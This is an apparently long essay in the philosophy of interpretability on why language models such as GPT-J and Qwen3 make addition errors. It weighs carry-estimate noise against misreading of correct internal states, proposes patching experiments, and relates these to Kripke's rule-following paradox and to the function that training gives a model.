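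The model often made errors when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rarely did when it was halfway between two. The best-fitting curve had noise (σ) of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. But the curve can't account for all the errors, because that much noise should make only about 4 per cent of the digits wrong in sums of three random numbers, and Qwen3-4B got 13.74 per cent wrong. The formula also fails for multiplication. When *Close enough?* applied it to products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, R² was −1.74, which is worse than a flat line.

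Wen and colleagues also tried to change the model's digits by moving its final state. At the last layer, the states form ten clusters, one for each printed digit. Each cluster divides further by carry, and wrong answers mostly lie in the sparse regions between clusters. The researchers took columns that sum to 3 and computed a direction from the average state for a 4 (carry 1) to the average state for a 5 (carry 2). They then pushed individual states along it:

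| Digit printed | Correct digit | Carry potential | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | about +0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.96 | about −0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.00 | about +0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | about −0.5 |

The wrong digits changed after smaller pushes than the right ones, as expected if errors lie close to a boundary. But the result comes from only four hand-picked sums, and it doesn't favour either view, because a state near the boundary could be a good estimate that the model rounded badly or a slightly wrong estimate that it rounded correctly.

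### A correct signal or a bad estimate

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often keeps a correct carry potential and fails when it selects the digit, which is close to the reading view. Their evidence comes from a method that corrects digits using the model's internal states. One probe reads the last digit of the column's sum from the final layer, and another reads the carry potential. If no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential can explain the printed digit, the method replaces it with the digit the probes imply. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26 to 89.56 per cent, repairing 30 per cent of the wrong digits and leaving 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged.

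Their formula describes a different fault because it adds the noise before the rounding. The rounding is always correct, but its input is sometimes wrong. In philosophers' terms, the middle of the model misrepresents the carry, and the later step correctly rounds that false estimate.

A further experiment seems to support the formula over the conclusion. Wen and colleagues replaced one probe at a time with the true value, and allowed no tolerance in the estimated potential:

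| Column sum from | Carry from | Digits right | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Probe | True value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True value | Probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helped much more than supplying the true column sum. The researchers conclude that the noisy carry estimate is the main bottleneck. If they are right, the fault is mostly in how the model builds the estimate, and the vehicle view describes it better than the reading view.

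The last two columns make this less certain. The two substitutions repaired nearly the same share of the wrong digits, 69.3 and 65.4 per cent. Most of the difference in overall accuracy comes from digits the model had already got right, where the carry probe introduced new errors. The carry is harder to read from the state than the column sum, but this is also true for digits the model gets right, so it doesn't show what went wrong in the others.

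In about two thirds of the failures, a probe could recover the right carry from the final layer, which is evidence for the reading view. In the other third it could not, either because the estimate was wrong or because the probe failed to recover a correct one. The column-sum probe also failed on almost a third of the wrong digits, so the carry may not be the only thing the model gets wrong.

The layer also matters. In Qwen3-4B, the column sum, the carry and the correct digit all become readable at about layer 24, but the correction works on the final layer, layer 36. There, a state that is about to produce a wrong digit usually lies in that wrong digit's cluster. A state could be correct at layer 24 and wrong at layer 36, in which case the two views would each be right about a different layer.

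### Columns that the model leaves out

A model can also get a carry wrong because it never uses the digits that determine it. The one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues propose has this effect whenever the next column sums to 9. Their account and the noise formula make different predictions for the same columns:

| Next two column sums | Carry potential | Carry due? | Wrong with noise of 0.05 | Wrong with one-digit lookahead |
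|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 0.50 | No | almost never | never |
| 9, 0 | 0.90 | No | 2% | 50% |
| 9, 6 | 0.96 | No | 21% | 50% |
| 9, 12 | 1.02 | Yes | 34% | 50% |

The last row covers 147 + 255. Sorting a model's errors by the second column would show which account fits the model better. If errors become more common as the values in that column bring the potential closer to 1, the model uses at least some of the information in the column.

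The fitted noise may partly reflect missing information. In a sum of three long random numbers, everything beyond the next column adds between 0 and 0.3 to the carry potential, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that read only the next column and assumed the average for the rest would therefore make errors in estimating the potential about as large as the noise that Wen and colleagues fitted. The best possible guess from the next column alone would give the right carry about 96 per cent of the time on a sample with equal numbers of each carry, and their carry probe reached 96.84 per cent. The match does not hold for sums of four and five numbers, where the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 but the fitted noise rose to 0.12 and 0.25.

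The dispute depends partly on whether the information is missing or merely noisy. If the units column never influences the state from which the model chooses the first digit of 147 + 255, that state cannot determine whether the digit is 3 or 4, so the later layers have no correct representation to misread. At best the state accurately represents something vague, such as "3 or 4", and at worst it is a guess.

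Baeumel and colleagues found that when a model wrongly starts the answer to 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, it tends to continue to 391, which is closer to the true sum, instead of 301. Information about the size of the sum evidently affects the digits that follow the error. The model may have computed that information only after choosing the 3, because both operands are still in the prompt and it can use them again at the next digit.

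### Decodable, used and represented

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to separate what a model's internal state contains from what the model uses. Available information is how much the internal state reveals about the correct answer, and used information is how much the output reveals about it. Used information can't exceed available information, and a wide gap between them means that the model leaves much of its information about the answer unused.

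Researchers found such a gap in a task without arithmetic. The prompt assigned values to names, continued with filler text and asked for one of the values. In the trials where Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance. With 1,024 tokens between the assignment and the question, the model answered none of 400 questions correctly. When the researchers repeated the assignment close to the question, it answered 399 correctly, so the model could use the value when it was nearby.

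Their definition needs care when applied to sums, because the operands determine the answer. A state that contains only 46 and 37 already has all the mutual information there is to have about 83, even though the model has not added anything. For addition, the relevant test is whether a simple probe can read the answer from the state, and how simple the probe has to be is partly a matter of judgment.

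Even if a quantity can be read from a model's internal state, the model might not use it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested whether a model relies on an intermediate value a + b to reach its final answer. Patching the part of the state that encodes the answer moved the model's prediction as expected in 90 per cent of pairs. Patching the part that encodes a + b, with the answer held fixed, did so in 0.3 per cent. The intact answer could have masked the effect of a + b, but patching a + b still made almost no difference after the experimenters removed the answer.

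By contrast, Baeumel and colleagues showed that a carry signal affects the output, which a probe can't establish. While Gemma-2-9B was working on 347 + 231, which has no carry, they replaced the activations of a group of neurons that handle the tens digit with those from 347 + 482, which has one. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

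A model's internal state represents the right answer during an error only if later layers normally use it. If a probe finds 83 in a part of the state that doesn't affect the output in any sum, that part is a by-product, and the model has not misread it. If the same part normally decides the answer and fails to do so only for 46 + 37, then the model has misread it in that sum, as the reading view holds. The probes of Sun and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues don't distinguish these cases, because neither group compared the effect of the probed signal in right and wrong runs.

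Asking the model again seldom brings out the right answer. Sun and colleagues' error detector caught 178 wrong steps in word problems, but telling the model that a step looked suspicious and having it redo the sum corrected at most 11.8 per cent of them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar prompt on Qwen3-4B, and it corrected 0.08 per cent of the wrong digits. This doesn't refute the reading view, since the model's later layers could misread the same state twice. But if the model can't reach a correct signal on a second attempt, it probably doesn't normally use that signal.

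Probe results on whole-number tokens need the same caution. When Štefánik and colleagues looked for correct results inside models that gave wrong answers, they counted a success if the probe found the correct result at any layer. If that result appears at one layer and is gone by the next, the model may have been computing the correct answer, or its internal value may only have come close to it briefly.

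### From digits to whole numbers

These findings may not transfer to the helix code. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 write one digit at a time, so the state before each digit has to determine both that digit and any carry from columns the model has not yet written. GPT-J produces an answer like 83 as a single token, and the Clock algorithm has no obvious counterpart to a carry estimate.

The geometry may differ too. Sun and colleagues found that the states for different first digits form a circle, but their sums all started with a digit from 2 to 9, so the data couldn't show whether 9 lies next to 0. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found 9 and 0 far apart. They suspect that models with multi-digit tokens have a similar structure, with carry signals mixed into the codes for several digits, but leave this open.

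A model that combines a rough estimate of a sum's size with its exact last digit also has to turn a continuous quantity into a choice between discrete answers. The same dispute arises over whether the estimate was wrong or the model handled a good one badly. Settling it takes experiments on failed sums in models where the helix code is well established.

### Locating the state behind a failed sum

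GPT-J is the best candidate, because its helix fits the sum state well and the layers that build the sum are fairly distinct from those that read it. It also gave hundreds of answers that were ten too low and hundreds that were ten too high, enough to study each kind of error separately.

An experimenter who projects the states from failed sums onto the helix should fit the helix only to sums that GPT-J gets right, leaving out every sum with the answer being tested. A partial shift on the circle of period 100 could mean that the state and the model's reading of it both contributed to the error. If their combined error is typically about 10 degrees, and only errors above 18 degrees change the tens digit, failed sums would have an average combined error of about 22 degrees. The failed states would then be shifted by about 22 degrees on average if all the error were in the state, by about 11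 degrees if the state and the reading contributed equally, and would be centred on the right answer if all the error were in the reading.

Averaging the failed states can also hide two kinds of failure. If half of them lie at the position for 73 and half at the position for 83, their average would look like a state midway between the two. The experimenter should therefore check each state's position separately.

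### Patching in a correct state

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran the nearest published test in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave Llama-3-8B, which has whole-number tokens, the same sums as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. When the model got a sum right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activations of about 50 neurons per layer, at the last token, from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 per cent of the failed additions. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

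The result shows that the same neurons can produce the right answer when they have the right activations. It can't show which step failed, because Naganna and colleagues copied activations in every layer from 16 upwards. A probe could first read the answer at layer 19, so the copied neurons include some that help compute the sum and others that help turn it into a token. Patching the late neurons alone might just write the donor's answer into the output. Copying only layers 16 to 18 in one run, and only layers 19 and up in another, would begin to separate these two steps.

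An experimenter could take GPT-J's last-token state after layer 18 from "50+33=", which the model gets right, and put it into "46+37=", which it gets wrong. Replacing the whole state would prove little, because the two runs would then be identical at the last token, except for whatever the later attention heads read from the operands. The model would probably print 83 whether or not the right answer was still inside when it made the original error.

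A better design splits the state into its helix part, which lies in the directions that the formula describes, and the remainder. The experimenter replaces only the helix part in one run and only the remainder in another. On the vehicle view, the helix part is wrong, so replacing it should repair the answer and replacing the remainder should not. On the reading view, the helix part was already correct, and something else, such as traces of the operands, caused the later layers to produce the wrong answer. Replacing the remainder should then repair the answer instead. The experimenter should also make the reverse transplant. If inserting the helix part from the failed 46 + 37 into a run on "50+33=" makes the model answer 73, the failed state does represent 73 to the later layers.

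A successful repair might only show that any clean state helps, which is also a concern about the embedding repair by Kadlčík and colleagues. Showing that the patch conveys a number requires a control, in which transplanting the helix part for 61 should produce 61.

Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training is another way to separate errors in writing the answer from errors in reading it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) splits a model at a chosen layer, calling the layers before it the writer and those after it the reader. It then tests all four combinations of writer and reader from two versions of the same model. The experiment found almost no interaction between writer and reader, but it used only 15 pairs of natural problems. The same design would suit Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from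 throughout its training. If an early checkpoint gets 46 + 37 wrong and a later one gets it right, an experimenter could join the first layers of one to the last layers of the other. This would work only if the two checkpoints represent numbers in similar enough ways, so the combined model would have to still solve the sums that both checkpoints solve.

### Giving the failed state to another task

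The remaining experiment has the model use the sum state for a different task. Suppose a model can answer whether a sum is greater than 78. An experimenter asks this about "50+33", replaces the helix part of the model's sum state with the one from the failed "46+37", and checks the answer. The model should answer "no" if the substituted state represents 73 and "yes" if it represents 83.

If the model also treats the state as 73 in the second task, the layers that turn sums into tokens are unlikely to be the cause of the error. If it treats the state as 83, the failed run did contain the right number, and the error arose when the model turned that number into a token. The late layers could still cause a wrong answer in both tasks if the tasks share them, so the experimenter would have to check which components each task uses.

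The transplant has to work on successful sums before we can use it to study failed ones, and it should be scored on the whole number. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) patched number representations in a comparison task and found that one kind of full-state patch usually gave the intended first digit but the wrong number. Scoring only the first digit would have made that patch look successful.

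The three views make different predictions for GPT-J's answer of 73 to "46+37=":

| Experiment | Vehicle view | Reading view | Looser content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the sum state | Near the place for 73 | Near the place for 83 | In between, as it also is for many sums the model gets right |
| Replace only the helix part | The answer becomes 83 | The answer stays 73 | Depends on how precise the donor state is |
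| Replace everything else | The answer stays 73 | The answer becomes 83 | Sometimes becomes 83 |
| Ask whether the sum is greater than 78 | "No" | "Yes" | Close to chance |
| Ask whether the sum is greater than 40 | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The last row tests the looser view. If the state means "ends in 3 and is around 80", the model should fail when the threshold is 78 but succeed when it is 40. If the model also failed at 40, the transplanted state would contain too little information about size to fit any of the three views.

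## Which function the model is supposed to compute

All of those experiments assume that GPT-J ought to answer 83 to "46+37=". A sceptic can accept that 83 is the sum and still ask why GPT-J should be adding. If it ought to compute some other function, 73 may be the right output, and no part of the model has gone wrong.

### A function that fits every answer

Kripke raised the same doubt about which function is being computed with his example of plus and quus, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose Alice, who has only added numbers below 57, answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her past answers fit either function.

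The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57. The sceptic grants that it is arithmetically correct, since 125 is the sum. It is correct in a "meta-linguistic" sense only if Alice meant addition by "plus", and the sceptic denies that any fact about her settles whether she did.

With a language model, nobody has to invent the rival function. GPT-J got 8,050 of the 10,000 two-operand sums right, so one can define

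J(a, b) = a + b, for the 8,050 pairs that GPT-J adds correctly

J(a, b) = whatever GPT-J printed, for the other 1,950 pairs

GPT-J computes J without a single mistake. Something other than its answers has to make addition the standard.

If we define the function GPT-J is supposed to compute by what it is disposed to do, and not only by what it has done, we still get J, because its dispositions include its mistakes. Most people first appeal to dispositions in Alice's case too, since she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Kripke objects that people are disposed to make mistakes. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025), a blog post about his book, imagines an adult called Johnson who always forgets to carry and so answers 115 to 68 + 57. We would naturally say that Johnson means addition and gets it wrong. If dispositions fixed what he meant, he would mean addition without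 carrying and would always be right.

### Sorting good dispositions from bad

Some philosophers still explain meaning by dispositions, but count only dispositions in normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Jared Warren's proposal that Jones means addition if Jones gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, when nothing such as drink or exhaustion is interfering. The share of wrong answers must also shrink towards zero as Jones answers more questions. The entry objects that Jones could meet both conditions while meaning some quus-like function and answering wrongly by its standard. To exclude every such function, the definition of "normal" would have to mention that Jones means addition.

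For GPT-J the proposal fails sooner. GPT-J does not get drunk or tired, and if it always prints its most probable token, it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Its error rate on these sums therefore does not fall with practice, and the same is true of the more accurate Llama3.1-8B.

A looser use of dispositions works better. Jackman argues in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that Kripke's opponents went wrong by tying a word's meaning to one particular set of dispositions. For Jackman, all of a speaker's dispositions contribute to the meaning, and one is mistaken when it conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched. Someone who calls a distant, badly lit raccoon a "cat" is mistaken because they would call it a raccoon from nearby, and they also hold that cats don't turn into raccoons when approached.

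Researchers could apply this test to GPT-J without looking inside it. Suppose it answers 73 to "46+37=" but 83 to "37+46=", 82 to "45+37=" and 46 to "83−37=". The first answer conflicts with the others, so GPT-J is wrong by a standard drawn from its own behaviour. The test would be less decisive for large operands, where GPT-J fails more often and there may be no settled pattern for an answer to violate. A model that never carried in any sum would also have few conflicting answers. Jackman accepts consequences of this kind, holding that if the sceptic found enough entrenched facts about Alice's usage that favoured quus, they would only show that she had, surprisingly, meant quus.

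### What a finite training set leaves open

Training gives a standard that doesn't depend on GPT-J's present answers, which is why Shea and Millikan both use a system's history to determine what it is supposed to do. Whenever the training text contained "46+37=83", the update made 83 more probable at that point and every other answer, including 73, less probable. J therefore differs from what training pushed the model towards.

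The sceptic can reply that training is finite too. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, compare a model's training examples to Alice's past sums, since any number of rules fit the examples but differ elsewhere. To see how models do extend addition, they trained several small pretrained models further on 50,000 sums with operands up to a fixed number of digits, then tested them on longer operands.

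| Model | Longest operand in training | Version | Right, up to that length | Right, 1–2 digits longer | Right, 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain text | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number code added | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain text | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number code added | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
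| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Digit columns marked | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain text | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number code added | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

The added number code resembles the helix code in that it represents each operand by its position on circles whose periods are powers of ten, together with a rough measure of its size. In Llama-3.2-1B it made the last digit of the sum easier to read from the model's internal state, raising a linear probe's accuracy from 12.7 to 84.8 per cent. The model still failed on operands three or four digits longer than those in its training, so a better code for numbers did not by itself determine which function the model would compute.

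This complicates the reply from simplicity. David Lewis held that Alice means addition because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". J is worse by up to 1,950 disjunctions. Lewis's critics object that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. They also point out that Alice knows what she means without working out which hypothesis is simplest. The second objection doesn't apply to GPT-J, because nobody credits it with direct knowledge of which function it computes.

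"Addition plus noise" makes predictions, such as that most errors will be off by ten and that errors will be more common on large operands. This gives it the same advantage over J that the plain Clock algorithm has over a version with the mistakes written in as exceptions. "Noise" here means causes that nobody has yet traced, not literal randomness.

"Addition up to 30 digits" describes Lucie-7B's behaviour better than "addition plus noise", although it is a more complicated rule. The model was right 98.60 per cent of the time within the trained range. If its mistakes were independent slips, equally likely in every column, it would be right about 97 per cent of the time at 32 digits, but it was right only 13.60 per cent of the time on operands of 31 or 32 digits.

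The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest for long sums, which may never have appeared in training, and much weaker for 46 + 37. Quus-like rivals to addition can differ from it only on sums missing from the training examples, and sums of two-digit numbers are among the most common in ordinary text. Even if 46 + 37 itself never appeared, the sums all around it did.

### Competence and performance

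Barman and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that the models never acquired the rule for addition. A system that had the rule, they argue, should extend it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually as it reached limits of memory or precision. They call such limits "performance issues". Linguists draw the same distinction between a speaker's competence, meaning mastery of a rule, and performance, meaning what the speaker manages on a given occasion.

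Distinguishing competence from performance lets one say that GPT-J can add and merely makes a mistake on 46 + 37. But the distinction can be abused, as in Rupert's example of a person said to have Federer's competence who never plays at that level. A claim of competence needs some sign that a removable obstacle kept the system from the right answer. Johnson's teacher can point to the forgotten carry as such a sign.

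There are signs that language models can learn more about addition than their scores show. On the longest sums, the plain version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 0 and a version with each digit's column marked scored 34.20 per cent, though the marks gave no information about carrying. On one reading, the plain model knew more about adding than it could show because it could not line up the digits. Barman and colleagues prefer to say that the marking changed how the model generalised from its finite examples. They acknowledge that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the numerals and applying the procedure. Copying neuron activations from successful runs also corrected failed additions in Llama-3-8B, so the model could finish those sums when it received suitable activations.

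Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right at 5 digits and 39 per cent at 35. With a constant chance of error at each digit, its accuracy would have fallen to 48 per cent, so the decline is close to what performance failures would produce. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to 0, when a constant error rate would have left it at 25. At 5 digits, Qwen3-32B carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct sums. This failure to follow the given steps isn't evidence against addition as the function, because a system can reach correct sums by another route.

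On the reading view, the line between competence and performance falls inside GPT-J, between the middle layers that do the addition and the later layers that corrupt the result.

### Likely text or true sums

There is a more realistic rival to addition than quus or J. Nobody trained GPT-J to add. It learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and for each token the training procedure computed a penalty,

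loss = −ln p(next token),

where p is the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next. A false sum in the text counts exactly as much as a true one. Averaged over many occurrences of a prompt, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Williams argues that if learning fixes a model's task function, as Shea holds, then what the model's states represent depends on the kind of training it had. Pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. True statements are often probable, but their truth plays no part in how the model is updated. Many chatbots are then trained further on human feedback, in which people compare answers and prefer those that are helpful and honest. In this training, the truth of an answer helps cause the change in the model, so Williams holds that producing true answers can become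 part of the task.

Two models with different tasks could therefore give the same answer, and one could succeed while the other fails. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. A pretrained model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds at predicting what people write, but a model whose task is to name the capital now fails. The sum of 46 and 37 cannot change in this way, so what people write about arithmetic can differ from the truth only if they write false sums.

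The philosopher Steve Petersen raises the same difficulty in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. If a language model writes that the earth is flat, Petersen says, readers can call this false by their own standards, as they can with an error in Wikipedia. But a theory of representation should explain how a state can be wrong by the system's own standards, and by those standards the model may be predicting tokens well. They propose judging a state by what training optimised it for, much as we judge that a stopped heart has failed at its function of pumping blood. Wentworth adds that this may not be the right solution.

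A state inside a model trained to predict text can still have the function of representing a sum. Williams allows that a purely pretrained model might represent real capitals as a step towards producing probable text. When continuing the words of someone bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then adjust the answer. Similarly, GPT-J's sum state could have the function of representing a + b because states that did so led to good predictions, given that most written sums are correct. This explains the state better than an account based on the particular strings of digits in the training text, because the helix formula treats every sum alike.

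Williams proposes deciding between two such explanations by adjusting a model's internal geometry to match either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. This test needs cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, many texts mention Australia alongside Sydney, although its capital is Canberra. Two-digit sums offer few such cases, but an experimenter could create some by training a small model on text in which 46 + 37 is always 73 and every other sum is correct. If that model still built the state for 83 and changed it to 73 at the end, the state would represent the sum even though the task was to predict text.

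### Judging a state by its predictions

One reader of the dialogue rejects function as the standard for error and proposes that a state is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. When a person's "horse" state switches on for a cow at night, the reader would ask what the person expects to see when they shine a torch at the animal. By this standard, if the person thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely, the state just means "horse or cow at night", and nothing is wrong. If the person confidently expects a horse and sees a cow, the state was mistaken.

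This proposal suits language models because their output consists of predictions. After "46+37=", the text nearly always continues with 83. Suppose it continues with 83 in 98 per cent of cases and with 73 in the other 2 per cent. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.10, while one that gives 73 a probability of 60 per cent and 83 only 30 per cent has a loss of about 1.19. We can tell that the second model predicts badly without appealing to evolution or design. Under this proposal, a model can also be at fault when its answer is right. A model that gives 83 a probability of 55 per cent and 73 a probability of 45 per cent prints the right number but still predicts the text poorly.

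As a standard for internal states, though, the proposal misclassifies reading failures. If the later layers misread a state that was right for the sum, the prediction is bad, so the state counts as mistaken. Two faults can also cancel. If the middle layers built the state for 73 and the later layers happened to turn it into 83, the prediction would be good and the false state would count as correct. One could amend the proposal to cover only the predictions that a state leads to when the later layers read it in their usual way, but this brings back the notion of a normal consumer, which the functional account was meant to supply.

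Other readers of the dialogue question the functional account from the opposite side. One points out that selection acts on a whole network, so later parts may correct a detector's mistakes. Another notes that if none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, there was no selection against calling one a horse. That reader suggests looking to future selection instead, since a friend may correct the person tomorrow. Future selection would provide no standard for GPT-J, because its released weights no longer change. The account based on past training has to rely on a general rule, learned from the sums that occurred in training, to cover those that did not.

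### Where the two standards disagree

A few wrong sums in the training text don't make the most probable answer differ from the true sum. The most probable answer to "46+37=" is 83 as long as no single wrong answer is more common, and it is hard to believe that more people have written 73 than 83. Unless something else in the prompt suggests otherwise, 73 is an error whether the model is supposed to predict probable text or compute true sums.

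The standards come apart when the surrounding text makes a false or unusual answer likely:

| Prompt | What addition requires | What likely text requires |
|---|---|---|
| "46+37=" on its own | 83 | 83 |
| "46+37=" after "68+57=115" and "27+35=52" | 83 | 73 |
| "2+2=" in an essay on Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 4 | 5 |
| "0.1+0.2=" in a page about rounding errors in computers | 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 |
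| "46+37=" in a worksheet with blanks for the answers | 83 | A blank or a new line |

The second row is a page of homework by a pupil who, like Johnson, never carries, so a good predictor of text would continue it with 73. A model could do this by building the state for 83 and then lowering the tens digit. The reading view describes this pattern, a correct internal state with an output that is ten too low, as a fault, but here the model would have predicted the text correctly. An experimenter who finds the state for 83 behind the answer 73 has therefore found a misreading only if the prompt gives the model no reason to imitate someone else's mistake.

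GPT-J's errors don't look like imitations of careless human mistakes. When people get a sum that is ten too low, the most common reason is a forgotten carry. Forgotten carries probably don't explain most of GPT-J's answers that are ten too low, and they can't explain its answers that are ten too high.

The model's non-numeric outputs all fail as addition, but some may be reasonable as predictions of text, because people often write a question mark, a space or a line break after an equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark's instruction to output only a number makes such continuations less likely, but a model without training on human feedback may not follow it. Researchers who want failures that count as errors by both standards should study only the wrong numbers.
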